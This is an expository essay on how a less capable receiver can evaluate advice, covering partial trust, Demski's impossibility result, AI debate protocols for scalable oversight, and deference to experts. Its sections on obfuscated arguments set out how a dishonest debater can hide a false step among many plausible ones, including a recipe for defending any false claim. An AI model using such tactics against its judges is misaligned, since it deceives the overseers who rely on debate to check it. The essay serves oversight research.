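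That worst-case difficulty does little to protect the receiver, because many cases are much easier. An advisor can mislead someone about the sum of twenty digits just by picking the large ones. The difficulty can even hurt the receiver, because to allow exactly for what a skilled advisor would choose, it would have to solve her selection problem itself, without her list of facts.

When the advisor reasons better than the receiver, checked claims are still safe, but the receiver can no longer interpret what the advisor left out. Cheap talk also becomes harder to interpret, because the receiver may not know what the advisor wants. A public commitment to a test helps only if the receiver can work out what each result implies.

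### Partial trust

A receiver that can't list every possible rule may still have a rough idea of how far to trust an advisor. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model someone who hears how a source is supposed to work but suspects that the evidence may really come from another one. If she trusts the stated source with probability τ, the chance she gives to seeing an argument when the claim is true is

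τ × (chance from the stated source) + (1 − τ) × (chance from the suspected source).

She does the same calculation for the case where the claim is false and then applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose the receiver initially thinks the claim is 50 percent likely to be true. An honest advisor would find a compelling argument with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If she is certain the advisor is honest, hearing a compelling argument raises her probability to 90 percent. Now suppose she thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the advisor is honest, and a 50 percent chance that the advisor can argue compellingly for anything. The probability of a compelling argument is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 if it is false. Hearing one raises her probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.55), or about 63 percent.

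Hearing a compelling argument also lowers her probability that the advisor is honest from 1/2 to 1/3, because an honest advisor finds one only half the time, averaged over true and false claims, while the kind she suspects always does. The 63 percent is therefore one third of the way from 50 percent, where a worthless argument would leave her, to 90 percent, where an honest advisor's argument would.

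| Trust before the argument | Probability of the claim after it | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 83% | 82% |
| 50% | 63% | 33% |
| 10% | 52% | 5% |

If the advisor fails to produce a compelling argument, the receiver knows that the advisor isn't the kind who can argue for anything. The receiver's probability for the claim then falls to 10 percent, as it would with complete trust. So a half-trusting receiver discounts a compelling argument but not the lack of one. If the advisor is in fact honest, the receiver's probability will average about 37 percent over many such claims, although half of them are true. Noor and Yang prove that the direction of such a bias depends only on the stated and suspected sources, while the amount of trust affects its size.

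In their model, the receiver's conclusion also depends on how surprising the evidence is. A text message asking for money is worrying from a relative, but from an acquaintance it suggests a scam. Suppose an honest advisor would find a compelling argument with probability only 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. The ratio is still nine to one, so a receiver who trusts the advisor completely still ends up 90 percent confident. A receiver with half trust now reaches only 52 percent, because such an argument is much more likely to come from someone who can argue for anything. A receiver therefore has good reason to be wary of a compelling argument on a question where honest experts rarely find one.

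When the receiver hears several arguments, her conclusion depends on whether she doubts each argument separately or doubts the advisor as a whole. Noor and Yang examine pairs of signals and treat each signal as coming separately from the mixture of sources. On that assumption, with half trust, ten compelling arguments would raise the probability from 50 to 99.6 percent, if an honest advisor's successes on the same claim are otherwise unrelated. But if the receiver thinks the advisor is either always honest or never honest, ten compelling arguments raise it only to 57 percent. That is less than the 63 percent after one argument, because even an honest advisor with a true claim would manage ten in a row only about a third of the time. For a receiver facing a single clever advisor, doubting the advisor as a whole seems more realistic.

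The model keeps the suspected source and the level of trust fixed, whatever the advisor claims about her methods. Noor and Yang acknowledge that a strategic advisor might adapt, and that her claims could give the receiver reason to trust her more or less. The receiver also has to supply the probabilities. A homeowner may have some idea how often surveyors can make a good case for a bad roof, but it is much harder to estimate how often a machine that reasons far better than its user could make a compelling case for something false.

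### Demski's impossibility result

Even a receiver with unlimited patience can't always do the full Bayesian calculation. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) continues his earlier work on people who mislead mathematicians by choosing which proofs to show them, but this time the receiver reasons about what the speaker chooses to say.

Suppose the receiver is certain that the advisor says only true things, and its beliefs obey all the laws of logic. It then gives zero probability to her saying anything that could be disproved. Suppose it is also open-minded about her, giving a positive probability to her saying any statement that could not be disproved, and that a program can calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy. A program could then tell whether any given mathematical statement has a disproof by searching for a disproof while checking whether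 the statement's probability is positive. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement, so no receiver can meet all these conditions at once.

A receiver that updates directly on mathematical facts can start with rough beliefs about hard statements and improve them slowly. A receiver that allows for selection updates instead on the fact that the advisor made a certain statement, so it immediately needs a probability that the advisor would make it. That probability depends on which statements are true, including some the receiver can't yet judge.

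The result assumes perfect logic and an advisor who might say anything. A practical receiver can drop either assumption. The receiver of the digit proofs considers only a few simple rules and does the calculation easily. The couple could assume their surveyor works from a standard checklist. A receiver can also use approximate beliefs and correct them as it finds mistakes.

These replies work well when the receiver understands the advisor's options. They work less well when the advisor reasons further than the receiver, because her most useful argument may be one that the receiver's simplified model leaves out. A receiver with approximate beliefs can correct its mistakes over time, but a clever advisor may exploit them first. Demski's result means that no computable method will be both perfectly logical and open to anything an honest advisor might say, but it doesn't rule out useful ways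 to allow for how the arguments were chosen.

### The case for ignoring clever arguments

A receiver that can't model an advisor at all might decide to ignore her arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) defends doing this on subjects one can't assess. A friend in business had complained to him that he couldn't find job applicants with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting a conclusion when the argument for it is valid. Alexander thinks most people are right to lack this skill.

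He describes reading fringe books about ancient history and finding them obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and the replies to the rebuttals persuaded him again. He concluded that he would find a well-argued case convincing whether or not it was true, so he went back to believing the mainstream historians, though he couldn't say where the fringe arguments went wrong.

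This is sound Bayesian reasoning if his premise is right. When a compelling argument is equally likely for true and false claims, hearing one should not change the probability that the claim is true. In the partial-trust model, ignoring the argument amounts to having no trust in the stated source. It also protects the receiver from being led step by step into something disastrous.

Someone who always sides with the established view will be among the last to accept surprising claims that are true. A receiver who follows this policy also still has to rely on some advisors. Alexander relies on historians, who chose what to put in their books, and he needs some reason to prefer them to the fringe authors.

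He also applies this policy only to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. The policy would not suit an argument about why a kitchen tap is dripping, because few people profit from false theories about taps and anyone can change the washer to see whether the dripping stops.

The receiver can also give an argument partial weight. Suppose someone finds a compelling argument for 90 percent of the true claims in a field and 60 percent of the false ones. After hearing a compelling argument for a claim, the receiver should raise her confidence in it from 50 to 60 percent. That is well below the 90 percent that complete trust would justify, but still better than ignoring the argument. To find how often true and false claims get compelling arguments, she would need to keep track of the arguments that convinced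 her and how the questions were eventually settled.

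## Having a second party test the argument

A receiver that cannot judge clever arguments can protect itself by ignoring them, but it then loses the good ones too. It could bring in a second party who reasons about as well as the advisor and gains by exposing her mistakes. Two advisors who take turns proving digits help only slowly, and for some infinite sums their estimate never settles. They do much better when one has to account for the whole claim and the other has to find a fault in it.

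### Recursive debate

Suppose Alice claims that the twenty square-root digits add up to 95, when the true sum is 78. The receiver is willing to work out one digit but not twenty. It asks Alice to split her total into smaller totals, and asks Bob, who gains if she loses, to pick a part he thinks is wrong. She then has to split that part, and so on.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
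|---|---|---|
| 101 to 120 total 95 | 101–110 total 54, 111–120 total 41 | 101–110 (really 37) |
| 101 to 110 total 54 | 101–105 total 19, 106–110 total 35 | 106–110 (really 18) |
| 106 to 110 total 35 | 106–107 total 8, 108–110 total 27 | 108–110 (really 18) |
| 108 to 110 total 27 | 9, 9 and 9 | 108 (really 4) |

The receiver calculates that √108 is about 10.392304, so the digit is 4 and Alice loses. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong too, so Alice can move her error but can't remove it. She can't gain by leaving out the low digits either, because her parts have to cover all twenty. A debate about a billion digits would take only about 30 halvings.

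Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check. Two AI systems argue, a person judges the last small step, and the developer rewards whichever system wins. If an honest debater can always beat a dishonest one, this training should favour honesty.

The last step can depend on judgement or observation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function line by line, and the second disputes a line that relies on a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

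In interactive proofs with a single prover, the verifier can rewrite the problem as a polynomial, but a person's judgement, such as an opinion of a rafter, can't be rewritten that way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems about such proofs fail when the verifier can only ask for judgements. The second party matters because competition between two provers makes up for this failure.

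The 2018 proposal came with a proof that debate can settle any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory. The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate about a logical circuit. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob named and 3 more to check it.

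Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob could pick the right half each time only because he knew all twenty digits.

### How a false step can stay hidden

In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how people debated physics questions under rules like these. The questions involved an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They recruited judges online and kept those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would find the debate topics hard.

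The first problems arose when dishonest debaters used familiar tricks, such as avoiding precise answers or using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later. Barnes and Christiano then made debaters state explicit claims and let their opponents ask what a claim meant. The debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that claim, had to answer, so the debater could no longer change the meaning to suit what came later.

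One tactic, the obfuscated argument, survived these changes. The dishonest debater broke a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of them false, and neither side could find the error. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong and that the argument must be wrong somewhere.

A small number shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. Bob uses an old theorem of Fermat's: if 8,633 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 7,020, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong. She argues as follows:

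1. No number from 2 to 47 divides 8,633.
2. No number from 48 to 92 divides 8,633.
3. A number below 93² that isn't prime must have a divisor of 92 or less, so 8,633 is prime.

Bob knows that step 1 or step 2 is false, but he can't tell which from the remainder of 7,020. If he disputes step 1, Alice keeps splitting the range from 2 to 47 in half until the receiver has to check a single number, such as 31. Since 31 doesn't divide 8,633, Alice wins. She also wins if Bob correctly disputes step 2 but guesses wrong later.

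Here Bob could try all 91 possible divisors and find that 8,633 = 89 × 97. Barnes and Christiano instead use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, but there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible divisors to check, and a common kind of encryption is secure only if nobody has a fast way to find the right one. Alice's side of the debate is easy because she needs only about a thousand halvings to get down to a single number.

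They also give a recipe for defending any false claim F in formal logic. Alice picks a statement A that neither side can judge better than by tossing a coin, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. She can defend any statement X in a similar way, using another such statement B and the claims "if B, then X" and "if 'if B, then X' is true, then X". When X is false, exactly one of these is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,048,576 claims, and only one is false. To pick it, Bob would have to guess 20 coin tosses correctly.

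Barnes and Christiano don't think the argument about primes would fool a careful judge. An honest debater could explain that mathematicians can easily spot a mistake in the proof of a primality test, while nobody can easily spot a missing factor. They found no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments. The honest arguments, too, were long and depended on every step. In one comparison, the honest side needed about 30 claims to write out less than half of its argument. The two sides' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100 versus 96 percent), and judges often would have needed to be 99 percent sure to favour the honest side.

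Judges therefore see almost the same thing whether an argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater says that a long argument is sound, and the other says that it must contain a mistake but can't find it. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in an obfuscated one.

They published examples of such arguments rather than win rates, so their work doesn't show how often the tactic succeeds against good opponents. But they believed they could construct one for every physics question they had studied. They concluded that a receiver can trust a long argument only if someone could find a flaw by checking steps at random, either because the argument is not too long or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

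This excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident of far more answers than they can defend with steps a layperson could check. An experienced surveyor may recognise a sound roof because she has seen hundreds, and her reasons for thinking it sound may be nothing like the argument she would have to construct for the couple.

### Writing out the whole argument

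The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prevents obfuscation by removing the repeated splitting. It has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, with her prediction of what a person would say about each.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The receiver judges that step. If it is wrong Alice loses, and otherwise she wins.

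A reviewer might ask Alice whether caffeine helps students learn, and tell her to leave out any study with a clear flaw. She would list her verdict on each of, say, 2,000 studies. If Bob disputed one verdict, an expert would have to read only that study. Alice can no longer hide a false step in a range that nobody has searched, because she has to write out every step and Bob can check each one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate, because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. The honest debater does only slightly more work than carrying out the reasoning once, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. They extend the result to judgements that vary from person to person by having Alice predict a probability for each verdict.

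However, Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by members of the same team, explains why this can be impossible. An AI may answer a question in a few steps using shortcuts it learned from its training data, while a version that people could check might be as long as that data. If Alice needs 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, she would have to write a million steps. If Bob could choose one of her 1,000 steps for her to explain, she would write only 2,000, but he would again have to know which one to choose.

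The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims she can. In a debate about primes, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate to look for factors of the product in a given range. If she gets it wrong, he can prove it because he knows the factors. But the test works only if Bob can create problems that look like Alice's and whose answers he already knows. For some problems based on scrambling functions like SHA-256, nobody knows how to do that.

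### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025, changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. In the version from July 2026, the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward that is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
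2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. He might say, for example, that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. A computer draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. If Bob's new probabilities disagree with his earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains on average by the size of the gap. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses.
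5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When they reach a subclaim that a person can judge, the receiver gives a verdict. Alice gains or loses the gap between that verdict and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she predicted the direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise by the same factor from each round to the next.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 percent and each subclaim 90 percent, and says that exactly one subclaim is false. His figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in the early steps. She then picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten, the receiver finds that the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is therefore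 zero, and Bob doesn't need to find the false subclaim to achieve this.

### The stability condition

Bob can also lie by spreading small errors over many subclaims. The protocol protects an honest Alice against this only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if the errors occur together in the most damaging way.

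Suppose we conclude that a drug works if more than half of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. The conclusion changes only if at least 15 of those 60, or a quarter of them, are wrong. If 15 of the 60 are chosen at random to be wrong, each has a one in four chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) contrast this kind of case with a bare majority, where a single error is enough to change the conclusion.

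| Argument | Errors that overturn it | ρ | Largest chance of a wrong conclusion if each subclaim is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies support the drug | 15 of the 60 | 4 | 4% |
| 50 of 99 studies support it | 1 of the 50 | 50 | 50% |
| A proof with 100 steps | 1 of the 100 | 100 | 100% |

In a debate with one round of splitting and stakes suited to ρ = 4, the three payments have weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Alice truthfully says that most of the 90 studies support the drug and Bob agrees completely, she earns 1/16.

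Suppose Bob lies and says there is a 20 percent chance that they do. Alice's first payment falls to 0.0125 on average. If Bob then tells the truth about the individual studies, his answers imply a probability of 100 percent, and Alice earns 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 gap between his two claims. To avoid that, he must claim there is an 80 percent chance that 15 of the 60 studies fail, which lowers his probability for each study to 80 percent. Alice picks one, the receiver confirms it, and she again earns 0.2. Bob loses 0.2125 either way, much more than if he had told the truth.

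With the 100-step proof and the same stakes, Bob benefits from lying. He again says 20 percent, claiming that one random step is false in 80 percent of cases. By that account, each step has a 99.2 percent chance of being true. Whichever step Alice picks, the receiver confirms it and she earns only 0.008. Her total is about 0.02, less than the 0.0625 she would have earned if Bob had been honest, although her proof is correct and she answered every question truthfully.

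### What the theorem proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result for an honest Alice and another for a dishonest one. Let d be the number of rounds of splitting. If Alice can answer all her own subclaims correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, regardless of Bob's strategy or computing power.

The second result doesn't require stability. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob keeps her average reward to at most

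(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin of error that can be as small as Bob's effort allows. In the example with stakes of 1/16, an Alice who is right 70 percent of the time can earn only slightly more than 0.044, while an honest one can earn 0.0625. A false argument loses on average even if it is obfuscated. An honest but unstable argument may lose too, because the protocol can't tell them apart.

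Bob's effort has to stay close to Alice's for this to be useful. The theorem measures his effort by how often he would have to consult Alice's own abilities, and bounds it by a constant times

q × 2³𐞥 × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question. With three subclaims, the first two factors come to 1,536. With ten, they come to about 11 billion, so Alice couldn't present 90 studies as 90 subclaims in a single round. She could offer three lines of evidence, any two of which would be enough. If all three are true, ρ is only 1.5.

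The margin η also has to be small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ten rounds, 1/η² must be more than 10¹³ if ρ = 4, but only somewhat more than 7,500 if ρ = 1.5. "Comparable effort" therefore fairly describes arguments with a few well-supported parts at each level, but not every stable argument.

The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it. It constructs the strategy by starting with crude probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice could detect an error, but those corrections require knowing the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope training would find a similar strategy. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so they recommend updating him several times for each update to her. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

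The 2025 version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the 2026 revision.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes responded to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short account of the protocol. She praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading.

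Her main reason is that a receiver could always avoid obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that might be one. She and Christiano had wanted a way to accept long, honest arguments while rejecting the obfuscated ones that look the same. Requiring stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step, so she thinks the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

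She sees two other reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short and stable argument. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But she thinks there are exceptions, such as an AI that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. The second is that someone might find a protocol that recognises when the debaters would have noticed a flaw, as mathematicians would in the proof of a primality test.

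Irving agreed with her and said his team wanted more experiments with people and better collections of test arguments. Jacob Pfau, another researcher on debate, asked why she wasn't more impressed. He thought the result should matter a good deal to people who hadn't already seen the problem as one of accepting honest arguments.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that an argument has a stable version when enough independent evidence supports the answer. They don't claim that most questions have stable arguments, and they leave open how often people can find such evidence and recognise that it is independent. In the 2026 revision, they defend the condition as natural when steps rest on imprecise judgements, because one should distrust a conclusion that depends on many such steps all being exactly right. They also suggest asking for Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and using the protocol for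 the rest.

Each side is right about a different kind of receiver. The 2025 result helps somewhat if the receiver mainly needs protection from deception, because Alice can no longer gain on average by hiding a false step. It helps very little if the receiver needs to learn from an honest expert with a long and delicate argument.

A debate also needs a second party who knows roughly what the advisor knows. Irving says that if Alice is a much stronger system than Bob, she may be able to make arguments he can't defend against. A debate doesn't correct people's systematic mistakes either. For example, if the receiver always trusts cheerful claims, Alice can steer the debate towards them.

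### Successors and a first test

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol that simplifies Bob's task. Alice splits her claim into parts and answers each one. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive, and she loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities he calculates from how the parts support the claim.

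Suppose the old roof will hold if more than half of its 30 rafters are sound, and the surveyor names 20 that she says are sound. If the roof won't hold, at most 15 are sound, so at least 5 of her 20 are rotten. Checking one of the 20 at random will then find a rotten one at least a quarter of the time, and ten random checks will find one about 94 percent of the time. If she names only 16, a single false claim could change the conclusion, and ten checks may catch it only 48 percent of the time. The couple could reject an argument that depends so heavily on one rafter.

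Bob doesn't need to know which rafters are sound, so in this example the couple could do his part themselves with a random number generator. The guarantee also covers each question separately. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer her own subclaims and keep ρ within the limit. If she gives a wrong answer, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she says. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would have a 95 percent chance of catching her.

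Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if Bob and the judge can learn about the final steps only by asking for verdicts on them. The number of questions they need grows as ρᵈ, which is on the order of a million for an argument that needs 100 true parts at each of three levels. This supports Barnes's view that fragile arguments remain a problem, and shows that a cleverer debate of the same kind won't solve it. Progress would require something more, such as some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts.

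In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi use such extra assumptions to do without the second party. According to Li and colleagues, their protocols work if the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The protocols also need a complete description of the calculation at the start. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps two parties but replaces the contest with mediation, because a liar can win a debate by being more convincing. The two parties look for the point on which their disagreement depends and acknowledge what is valid in each other's case.

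In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long reading passages. A stronger model judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth round.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its probabilities remained erratic. In a sample debate, it gave values near 50 percent for every subclaim, even though it could read the passage. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

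Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory, but they attribute it not only to the models' size but also to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. Their evidence for the mismatch is weak, because a model that can't split a claim into relevant parts can't play the game, whatever its incentives. They acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow. They also didn't measure obfuscation, so the experiment doesn't test whether an estimator can resist an argument with a hidden flaw.

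## When an advisor's record justifies deference

A debate needs an advisor who can break her reasons into steps and a second party who can judge those steps. A surveyor who recognises a sound roof because she has seen hundreds may be unable to break her reasons down this way. But the couple can still find out what happened to the roofs she assessed before.

A receiver defers to an advisor when it adopts her estimate, or acts on it, without following the reasons behind it. The receiver then needs grounds for trusting her, which her record of past estimates can provide. The partial-trust model took the level of trust as given.

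### The value of free advice

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who gets free evidence before making a decision can expect to do at least as well as by deciding without it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is equally correct relative to that evidence. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes had raised the same problem decades before Ayer. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result before Good in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

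An advisor's estimate is also evidence. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, give the example of a $1 bet on a horse called Red Rum, which pays a profit of $1 if he wins. A woman thinks Red Rum has a 50 percent chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing to her on average. A tipster offers her a free forecast. She expects him to predict a win half the time, and she thinks Red Rum wins 70 percent of the time after such a prediction and 30 percent of the time otherwise. If she bets only when the tipster predicts a win, she expects to gain 70 − 30 = 40 cents on each bet. Since she expects to bet only half the time, listening to him is worth 20 cents on average.

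For the general proof, let P(k) be the probability that she receives advice k, and let EU(a | k) be the expected value of act a given that advice. If she listens first, she can expect

Σ P(k) × max EU(a | k),

where she picks the best act separately for each k. If she decides now, she has to pick one act for every case, and can expect only

max Σ P(k) × EU(a | k).

A receiver can expect to do at least as well by hearing the advice before she acts as by acting without it, because she can still do what she would have done anyway. She can expect to do better unless the same act is best whatever the advice turns out to be.

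The tipster doesn't have to be competent or honest. If she knew he was usually wrong, she could bet when he predicted a loss. But the theorem measures the value of advice by her own beliefs. If Red Rum actually wins only 40 percent of the time after a favourable forecast, she loses an average of 20 cents per bet and would do better to ignore him.

In the example with three numbers, a hostile advisor could raise the average error from 1.5 to 2.25 because the receiver treated each proof as randomly selected when she had chosen it by a rule. If the receiver had known her rule, it could have expected to lose nothing by listening. Good's theorem therefore shows that advice is safe on average for a receiver that already knows how to interpret it.

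The theorem also needs several assumptions that can fail:

- **The evidence must be free in every sense.** Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A summary of the plot costs nothing, but it would spoil the novel.
- **The receiver must have exact probabilities.** *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, under plausible accounts of how such people should decide. The evidence itself can be uncertain, however, as Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved.
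- **The receiver must be able to tell what it has learned.** Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with an unmarked clock.

The clock has one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can narrow the position only to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she now thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one. If the hand is at an even number, she comes to favour odd numbers instead. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is even, or 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is odd. Before looking she would buy neither, but after looking she would always buy the losing one. She can foresee this, so she should refuse to look.

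Contrary to some philosophers, Ahmed and Salow argue that it is far from obvious that people can always tell what their evidence is, so Good's theorem is not the platitude it appears to be. A receiver that half understands an argument may be like a person who can't tell what their evidence is, because it doesn't know exactly what the argument has established.

### Letting the advisor decide

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) examines what a receiver has to believe about an expert in order to defer to her. Reflection, the principle that the receiver should adopt the expert's opinions on learning what they are, is too strict because an expert can be unsure whether her own opinions are the ones to follow. If the receiver knows that they are, it knows something she doesn't and has reason to depart slightly from her opinions.

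New Reflection, a popular repair, is too lenient. It requires adopting the opinions the expert would have if she also learned that she was the expert. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities, and the expert always gives 80 percent to the false one. If she learned that these were the expert's opinions, she could work out which possibility was true. New Reflection therefore permits deference to her, although anyone who acted on her actual opinions would always bet on the wrong possibility.

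Dorst and colleagues propose a principle in between, which they call Total Trust. It requires, for every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the receiver's own best guess. If the couple learn that the surveyor expects the roof to last at least ten years, they should expect at least ten years too. The same principle implies that if her estimate is at most ten years, they should expect at most ten. It also covers claims, since a claim can count as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false.

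"Deference Done Better" proves that Total Trust holds exactly when the receiver would prefer, for every possible decision, to let the expert's probabilities decide, which it compares to giving someone power of attorney. The roof example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose the couple expect only eight years from roofs to which the surveyor gives ten or more, so Total Trust fails. They are offered a choice between $1,000 for every year the roof lasts and a fixed sum just under $10,000. The surveyor would choose the yearly payments whenever she expected ten years or more, but in those cases the couple value the payments at only $8,000. They would therefore rather take the fixed sum than let her decide.

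Total Trust is also equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, provided the measures of accuracy cover estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of claims.

A receiver can trust an advisor in this sense without copying her figures. The LessWrong forum post *local trust* describes an advisor who is overconfident when she says 75 percent but is still worth putting in charge. The surveyor could be such an advisor if she gives each of the following figures to a third of all roofs.

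| Her figure | Roofs that last |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 95% | 99% |

When the advisor gives a roof at least a 75 percent chance of lasting, it lasts 84.5 percent of the time, so the couple can trust her at that threshold. They can trust her at the other thresholds too. Suppose they gain $28,000 from buying a house if the roof lasts and lose $72,000 if it doesn't, so buying is worthwhile only if the roof has more than a 72 percent chance of lasting. Without advice they wouldn't buy, because only about 60 percent of all roofs last. If they let her decide, they lose an average of $2,000 when she says 75 percent and gain an average of $27,000 when she says 95 percent. Their average gain across all houses is about $8,300. They could raise it to $9,000 by treating her 75 percent as 70 percent and turning those houses down, but letting her decide is still far better than ignoring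 her.

Suppose instead that only 80 percent of the roofs she rated at 95 percent lasted. The couple could not let her decide on a purchase that is worthwhile only if the roof has a better than 90 percent chance of lasting. They could still use her figures after correcting them, in this case by treating 95 percent as 80 percent.

Trusting an expert about each claim separately is not enough for Total Trust. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, to which the receiver assigns probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent. A bet gains 29 in the first outcome, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so the receiver expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The expert would accept the bet under each of the three opinions she might hold, even though the receiver would be right to defer to her on any single claim. A good record on yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't by itself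 justify letting an advisor make decisions that depend on several uncertain things at once.

Most deference is also limited to particular subjects. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Total Trust describes what a receiver must believe about an advisor on a given subject. The receiver needs a scored record to find out whether that belief is justified.

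### Scoring a record

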